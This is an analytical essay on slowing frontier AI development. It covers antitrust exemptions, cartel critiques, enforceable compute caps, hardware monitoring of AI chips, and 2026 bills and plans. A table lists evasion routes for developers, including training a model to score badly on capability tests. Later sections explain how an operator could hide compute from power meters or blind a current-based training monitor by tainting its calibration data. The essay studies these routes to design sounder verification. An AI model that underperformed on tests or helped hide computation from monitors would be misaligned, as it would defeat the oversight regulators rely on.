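Specialists mostly prefer guidance to an antitrust exemption. For the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), a panel of antitrust experts considered an agreement to slow the release of new AI capabilities. The most common answer was that the companies need no exemption but that guidance would help. One respondent objected even to weighing safety against competition, arguing that this would take the agencies beyond their expertise and invite other industries to seek similar treatment for other good causes. The Chamber, a business lobby, published the answers without names or a count. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, Evan Miller, a lawyer at the firm V&E, also writes that companies already have more room for joint safety work than the debate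 over a waiver suggests.

Congress could offer firmer protection by amending existing laws. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act guarantees that courts will judge joint research projects under the rule of reason, and it can limit damages to the actual loss, but it excludes agreements to restrict output. Felstead suggests extending it to pauses with a specific safety trigger, a time limit and outside review. A 2015 statute exempts companies from antitrust law when they share information about cyberattacks. Congress could write a similar exemption for sharing information about dangerous AI capabilities, which would cover warnings between labs but not a joint decision to stop.

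A law that ordered developers to stop at a given threshold would largely remove the legal problem, because companies don't conspire by obeying a statute. Amodei's November plan and several bills in Congress would be steps toward such a law. Companies may lawfully lobby for one together, even if it would hurt their competitors. The ban on televised cigarette advertising came about in much this way.

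### Safety agreement or cartel?

Critics suspect that the AI companies want an antitrust exemption more to shield themselves from competitors than to protect people from AI. Godoy (2026) reports in *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* that FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson, giving his personal opinion, said "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for regulation and an antitrust exemption together. He thinks the regulation would keep newcomers out. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption "a ruse". Aidan Gomez, who runs the smaller Canadian developer Cohere, objected that a few commercially aligned companies should not write the rules "behind an antitrust waiver". He has an interest in saying so, but Cohere is also the sort of competitor those rules could shut out.

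Economics gives these critics considerable support. Developers can profit from a joint slowdown even if their models endanger nobody, so a company's support for one doesn't prove that it believes in the danger. Safety rules can also burden small companies more than large ones. A testing programme that costs $50 million a quarter would take 0.3% of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026, but half the revenue of a company with quarterly revenue of $100 million. Industries have misused safety to hinder competitors before. In the 1980s, makers of steel pipes for electrical wiring paid for people to join a fire-safety association and vote against allowing plastic pipes. They lost in the Supreme Court in 1988.

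David Sacks, a former Trump administration official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government, and wrote that if they didn't, "we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory capture". This is a fair test for steps a company can take alone without falling behind its rivals, such as admitting evaluators, which both companies have promised to do. It is a poor test for a slowdown, because sincere and cynical developers alike would refuse to stop while their rivals carried on.

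President Trump said that strong regulation would drive the companies "into oblivion and bankruptcy", which is almost the opposite of Sacks's objection that it would protect them. In reply to the cartel charge, Amodei says he wants only a narrow waiver, with the government mediating or at least permitting the talks. But Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* describes the companies as asking both Congress and regulators for a broad exemption. Senators tried to add an exemption to the annual defence bill (Gold, 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*), but Josh Hawley, a Republican senator, said there was "no world" in which he would agree to one.

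It is better to judge an agreement by its terms than by the motives of the companies that sign it. Developers who want to reduce danger do not need to discuss prices, divide up customers or limit sales of existing models, so an antitrust exemption could leave all of that illegal. It is harder to decide how to treat newcomers, because leaving them out of a slowdown would give them the lead, while including them would protect the companies already in front, which a cartel would also want. One answer is to limit only models above a certain level of capability, so that a small developer could grow freely until it reached that level, but the leaders would still gain if they chose the level.

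## What an enforceable limit on AI developers would need

Formula 1 can enforce its limits because the FIA decides who races, measures what the teams do, inspects their accounts and can take away testing time or points. The teams also need one another, since none can hold a race alone. AI developers have no such governing body, but in late 2026 American lawmakers and Anthropic's chief executive proposed rules that would create some of these conditions.

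### Five conditions

Nobody decides who may develop AI, so new competitors can enter. Controlling the supply of advanced chips could partly make up for this, because a company that can't buy or rent them in large numbers can't train a frontier model. Rules on chip sales and cloud rental could therefore restrain companies that hadn't signed the agreement, though not Chinese developers that use Chinese chips.

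Inspectors can count chips, but finding out what the chips are computing is harder. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) contrasts this with nuclear inspection. Weapons need uranium enriched to a higher level than power stations do, and inspectors can measure that level. Permitted and prohibited computations leave no physical trace that distinguishes them.

Auditors' access has improved quickly. Anthropic agreed in October to let the nonprofit METR assess its models and safety practices, according to *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (The Straits Times, 2026). *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the White House has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. But an auditor who can judge a model's safety can't necessarily certify how much computing went into it.

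Penalties are still mostly financial. New York's new AI law allows a fine of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). At its third-quarter 2026 rate, Anthropic's revenue would cover that fine in about eight minutes. Losing research computing, or permission to release a model, would reduce a developer's lead.

AI developers meet the condition of a shared interest in the product least well, because they have no shared income comparable to a sports league's television money. They do share an interest in avoiding a disaster, but it restrains them only to the extent that they all believe in the danger.

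### What to limit

Leicht (2026) complained in November, in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, that nobody knows what pacing would mean in practice. The main candidate limits differ in how an auditor would measure them and in what developers would do instead of the restricted activity.

| Limit on | How to measure it | How to evade it | Where competition would go |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | Audited accounts | Book research as another cost, or let a partner pay | Cheaper chips, better algorithms |
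| Computing for research and training | Logs of every job, checked against the number of chips | Label research as safety work or customer service | Algorithms, researchers, copying rivals' models |
| Chips | Deliveries, inspections, satellite images | Hidden sites, chips rented abroad | Faster chips, more efficient software |
| Capability growth | Standard tests | Train a model to score badly | Abilities that the tests miss |
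| Release | Launch dates | Give the model to selected partners | Use inside the company |
| Internal use of new models | Job logs, evaluators on site | Let a friendly start-up do the research | Older or smaller models |

A spending limit is simple to explain but probably fits AI worst. A dollar buys more computing each year, so a fixed budget would allow ever faster development. A developer with a rich parent company could also get chips or staff below cost.

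Limiting the computing used for research is closer to Formula 1's limits on testing, and it leaves chips free for customers. In an example from *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026), a developer cuts research on capabilities from 64% of its computing to 19%, and the share serving customers rises from 19% to 51%. Larsen and Dean estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, by about a year.

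A cap on computing would make copying more attractive, since training on a rival's output takes fewer experiments than original research. It would also raise the value of researchers who can do more with less computing.

Limiting capability directly would avoid these substitutions if anyone could measure it well. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed common limits based partly on perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) note in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* that, by his own account, the figure is hard to compare across companies and misses improvements made after the first stage of training. They add that developers could game it, for example with a very capable model that never used the letter Z and so predicted ordinary text badly.

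Limits on release dates are the easiest to check. A limit on internal use would also cover a developer's own research with the model, but breaches are much harder to see from outside. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, argues that a limit on internal use needs the same verified accounts of computing as a cap does, because a developer could break the limit by running the forbidden work on unmonitored chips.

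### Checking what chips are doing

Within one country, an auditor can read a company's logs, interview its staff and rely on courts to punish false statements. Rival states would not trust each other's logs or the software that produced them, so researchers have looked for signals that an inspector could measure from outside an AI chip.

Electricity is an obvious one, since every computation uses some. The difficulty is that the energy per operation depends on the number format, the data and the voltage, all of which the operator controls. Suppose declared work fills a fraction $h$ of a machine's capacity and costs between $r_{lo}$ and $r_{hi}$ per operation, while hidden work costs $r_{cov}$. The operator can run the declared work as cheaply as possible and spend the difference on hidden work. Leaving aside overheads such as cooling, the hidden share of capacity can reach

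$$\frac{h\,(r_{hi}-r_{lo})}{r_{cov}}$$

provided the hidden work fits into the machine's free time. If the declared work fills half the machine and costs between 0.8 and 1.2 units, and hidden work costs 0.5, the operator can hide work equal to 40% of capacity.

Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, measured these quantities on Nvidia A100 chips. In the worst case, a power meter could not rule out hidden work equal to 116% of the machine's capacity. The figure can exceed 100% because hidden work may use a faster number format than the declared work. If the inspector could also re-run the declared work and the operator accepted the tightest restrictions studied, the figure fell to 5.9%. An agreement is therefore far easier to police if inspectors can repeat calculations than if they can only read a meter.

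A second approach checks the pattern of a chip's work rather than the amount. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, clamped a sensor to the power supply of one Nvidia H200 chip and recorded the current while the chip did permitted work. A program that had learned only from those recordings flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second windows that contained training. It also caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among permitted work, typically within three seconds.

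The method depends on the operator being honest when the initial recordings are made. An operator could keep the monitor from detecting one kind of disguised training by slipping about 90 seconds of training into the 28 minutes of recordings used to set the alarm's threshold. The monitor would still detect openly run training, so testing it that way would not reveal the problem. Kimpson also used a small model and did not test against an operator who adjusted the disguise to avoid detection.

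Monitoring a whole data centre raises further problems than monitoring one chip. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) relies on synthetic data, and its detector would also pick up any small training runs that an agreement allowed. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a device that records network traffic for inspectors to check later, but the design is still schematic.

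None of these sensors can find undeclared data centres. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests finding them through inspections, suppliers' records, satellite images and whistleblowers, and by searching building plans for hidden rooms, as nuclear inspectors already do.

In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) thought that physical access to data centres could often make up for missing technology. In *Recent work on AI workload verification*, however, the blogger David (in Somerville) (2026) concludes that a treaty to stop training now would probably mean shutting data centres down, because the tools that would let them reopen aren't ready. A shutdown is easy to verify but takes away the models people already use, so better sensors would reduce what people lose under an agreement.

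### The plans of 2026

At the end of November, Amodei (2026) outlined a federal law with five elements in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Developers would assess the risks whenever they began training a frontier model or using one internally. Government agencies or licensed testers would examine the models, and the government could block their training and internal use as well as their release. Outside evaluators would work inside each company with roughly the same access as an employee. Developers would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable new model to improve future ones. The fifth element, as Parekh summarises it, would block models whose capabilities had got ahead of their safety and security.

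Amodei rejects a pause, and the plan has no ceiling on spending, chips or total computing. Anthropic has adopted a shorter wait of 14 days and delayed the start of its next model's training from November to January at the earliest. It is also moving more than 100 technical staff from capabilities work to safety and security. These steps are more concrete than the promises developers made in September, but Amodei calls them experiments, so Anthropic could drop them.

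These waits would probably buy only weeks or months, less than the extra year or two that Amodei's September essay argued could greatly reduce the risk. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates that a 60-to-90-day wait would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and a 14-day wait by about two weeks. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, explain that researchers would carry on with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. The delay grows over later generations of models, and they estimate that a 60-day wait would postpone superintelligence by 126 days. Both estimates come from versions of the AI Futures Project's model, so their agreement isn't independent confirmation. In Lifland's version, Anthropic's postponed training run delays dangerous capabilities by only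 two or three days, although he thinks the true figure is slightly higher.

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) objected to Amodei's earlier essay on the grounds that the company proposing the rules was winning the race. A uniform waiting period is less suspect than a freeze, since it applies to each new model and leaves followers free to catch up. Blocking models until their safety improves is more suspect, because a rich developer can afford more testing.

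Three proposals were before Congress in early December. According to Hashim and colleagues, each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up tests for advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. California is considering its own bill, SB 27.

| Plan | What it would limit | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei's outline | Early research use of new models; models whose safety lags | Spending, chips, total computing |
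| FRONTIER Act | Models the government finds dangerous | The general pace; no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Release without prior approval | Spending, total computing |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Unsafe models, inside or outside the company; growth in capability or inputs, if the regulator chooses | Most of this for 18 months |
| California SB 27 | Share of computing for research; early research use of new models | Total computing; research with smaller models |

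SAFE comes closest to limiting how fast developers can advance. It would let the regulator set bounds on "the rate of growth in capabilities or on inputs", and inputs could presumably include computing. But the bill leaves the numbers to the regulator, so developers could not tell from the text whether it would slow them. The regulator's power to issue emergency halting orders would begin almost immediately. The July version of the FRONTIER Act aimed at uniform national standards, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), but the revised version lets states keep stricter rules.

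SB 27 is more specific about what it limits. From April 2027, it would cap the share of computing that the largest developers use for frontier research, and make them wait before using a new model in that research. The bill doesn't yet specify the share or the waiting period. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), who have advised one of the bill's sponsors, support it but identify serious gaps in *Analyzing SB 27*. Both limits cover only models trained with more than $10^{25}$ operations, and better algorithms may soon make models below that threshold good enough to do the research. Independent checks of the computing figures would not begin until October 2028, 18 months after the cap takes effect.

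Existing state laws require AI developers to disclose information but do not limit how fast they develop AI. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes the California, New York and Illinois laws as covering transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports. California's has been in force since January 2026, and the other two take effect at the start of 2027. The Illinois law also requires annual independent audits from 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). A developer could double its spending every year and still comply with all three. But the laws do require companies to produce records that an auditor would need to enforce a limit later.

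### Developers outside the agreement

An American law would not bind Chinese developers. Parekh reports that Amodei puts the American lead over China at no more than six to twelve months in most cases. If a 60-day wait slowed American developers by 126 days and did not slow Chinese developers, it would use up between a third and two-thirds of that lead.

Parrack's *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (2026) argues that the more important advantage is in computing, where the United States leads by about nine to one. Epoch AI's *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (2026) estimates that one of China's largest AI data centres has about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest. As AI takes over more of the research, Parrack expects a country with more chips to advance faster because it can run more artificial researchers.

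For a rough sense of how far this advantage goes, suppose the United States has 9 units of computing and China has 1, and developers in both countries use 64% of it for research. The Americans then have 5.76 units for research and the Chinese 0.64. A 15% cap would leave the Americans 1.35 units, still about twice China's amount. But if four equal American companies shared those units, each would have 0.34, and a Chinese government that pooled its developers' chips would have nearly twice as much as any one of them. Parrack lists this among the objections to pacing. An American agreement might have to let its members share research, which would add to their antitrust risk.

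Slower American progress might also slow China. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) points out that Chinese companies would have weaker American models to copy and less advanced research to steal. That is plausible for companies that rely on copying, but a limit would do little to slow a Chinese developer with its own ideas and enough chips.

American chip controls are meant to keep advanced chips from China. Since 19 November 2026, data centres abroad that supply significant computing to Chinese companies have needed an American licence for such chips (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026) reports, citing unnamed sources, that the Chinese developer Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to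 double to a year or more if it loses access to computing abroad entirely. Amodei backs three further bills to tighten the controls, as does Mowshowitz in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026).

Some chips get past these controls. At a Senate hearing in December, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, faced questions about chips reaching China through a company called Megaspeed, which he said he had known nothing about. Tighter controls also give China more reason to build its own chips and make it harder to ask Beijing to cooperate.

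An agreement among American companies therefore seems to carry little risk if the aim is a delay of some months. Lifland thinks making AI safe will take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead, so an agreement will probably have to include China. He wants the United States to pause first to show that it is serious. Such a sacrifice would be reassurance of the kind Kydd studied, with the usual danger that the other side accepts the concession and keeps developing AI. A less risky first step is to prepare ways to verify compliance. IFP, an American think tank, recommends that Washington use its existing AI talks with Beijing for this.

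Open-weight models are a separate problem, because nobody can recall a model that people have already downloaded. A limit on frontier developers would give the makers of open models time to catch up, and customers could then switch to those models. A law that exempted small developers would need to cover them as they approached the frontier. SB 27 does this by covering companies that spend more than $1 billion a year on frontier research, but companies may arrange their spending to stay below that threshold.

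New entrants mostly have to rent their chips, so cloud providers could report on these companies. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes that providers tell the American government twice a year how much computing each customer has used. A customer could split its work among several providers, so they would have to compare records.

### A computing cap on the Formula 1 model

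Suppose a law limits capabilities research to 15% of each developer's computing. One developer has a million chips of equal power, which can supply 336 million chip-hours in two weeks. It logs every job and sorts the jobs into categories such as research, customer service and safety work. Every two weeks it publishes the totals, signed by its chief executive, finance chief and head of research, as the heads of a Formula 1 team sign its accounts.

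An auditor checks the total against chip deliveries and electricity bills to make sure that no large block of chips is missing from the log. It then examines a random sample of the projects that the developer did not count as capabilities research, and finds that one listed as safety work produced training data for the next model.

| | Million chip-hours |
|---|---|
| Available in two weeks | 336 |
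| Limit on capability research | 50.4 |
| Declared by the developer | 48 |
| Found by the auditor | 56 |
| Excess | 5.6 |
| Penalty at ten times the excess | 56 |

The penalty, modeled on the FIA's rule for wind tunnels, is a cut in research computing that a rich owner can't pay to avoid. The cut is larger than one period's allowance, so the regulator spreads it over the next ten periods, and the developer loses 11% of its research computing for 20 weeks.

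The scheme is weakest where the auditor has to decide what a project was for. Airflow simulations are easy to recognise, but much safety research also makes models more useful. Larsen and Dean would count any work that improves capabilities, even if it also improves safety. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, also prefer to count too much rather than too little. This closes a loophole but discourages some safety research. Another gap is that some customers' contracts forbid the developer to store their conversations, so an auditor can't read them to check that the customer wasn't the developer's own research team.

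Dean and Larsen (2026) concede on the proposal's website that their basic method isn't robust enough to verify a slowdown. They think auditors could limit the error to about 6% with extra measures. If that means 6% of all computing, the error here is 20 million chip-hours, more than three times the breach. The regulator could then punish only much larger violations, and developers would learn to keep their violations within the margin of error.

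A percentage cap also encourages developers to buy more chips. A developer that wants one more chip for research can buy about seven and use the other six for customers. Total spending could rise, and research would speed up as the company grew. Formula 1 avoids this by setting absolute amounts, but an absolute cap on AI research would need regular cuts to offset better algorithms.

A flat percentage gives the most research computing to the developer with the most chips. A sliding scale like Formula 1's would reduce the leader's 15% to 10.5%, but the regulator would first have to determine which developer was leading. Developers would have a reason to hide their best models, which racing teams can't do with their cars during a race.

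The tenfold penalty may also deter less than it does in racing, where cheating is worthwhile only if the chance of being caught is below one in ten. In AI, an early experiment may lead to a model that speeds up all later experiments. If a chip-hour today is worth twice as much as one during the penalty period, cheating is worthwhile whenever the chance of detection is below one in five. Slow audits weaken the deterrent further, and under SB 27 the first independent check would come 18 months late.

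Research can also be done outside the company. The FIA counts work that a sister company does for a team toward the team's cost cap, and an AI regulator could treat a developer's subsidiaries the same way. The regulator would struggle with an independent start-up that rented the developer's model, made a discovery and then sold itself to the developer. The auditor could count the start-up's computing when the sale happened, but the developer would already have the discovery.

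A regulator that caught the leading American developer breaking the cap would have to slow it for 20 weeks while Chinese developers carried on. Officials who feared losing the lead might settle for a fine, and developers who expected that would have little reason to comply.
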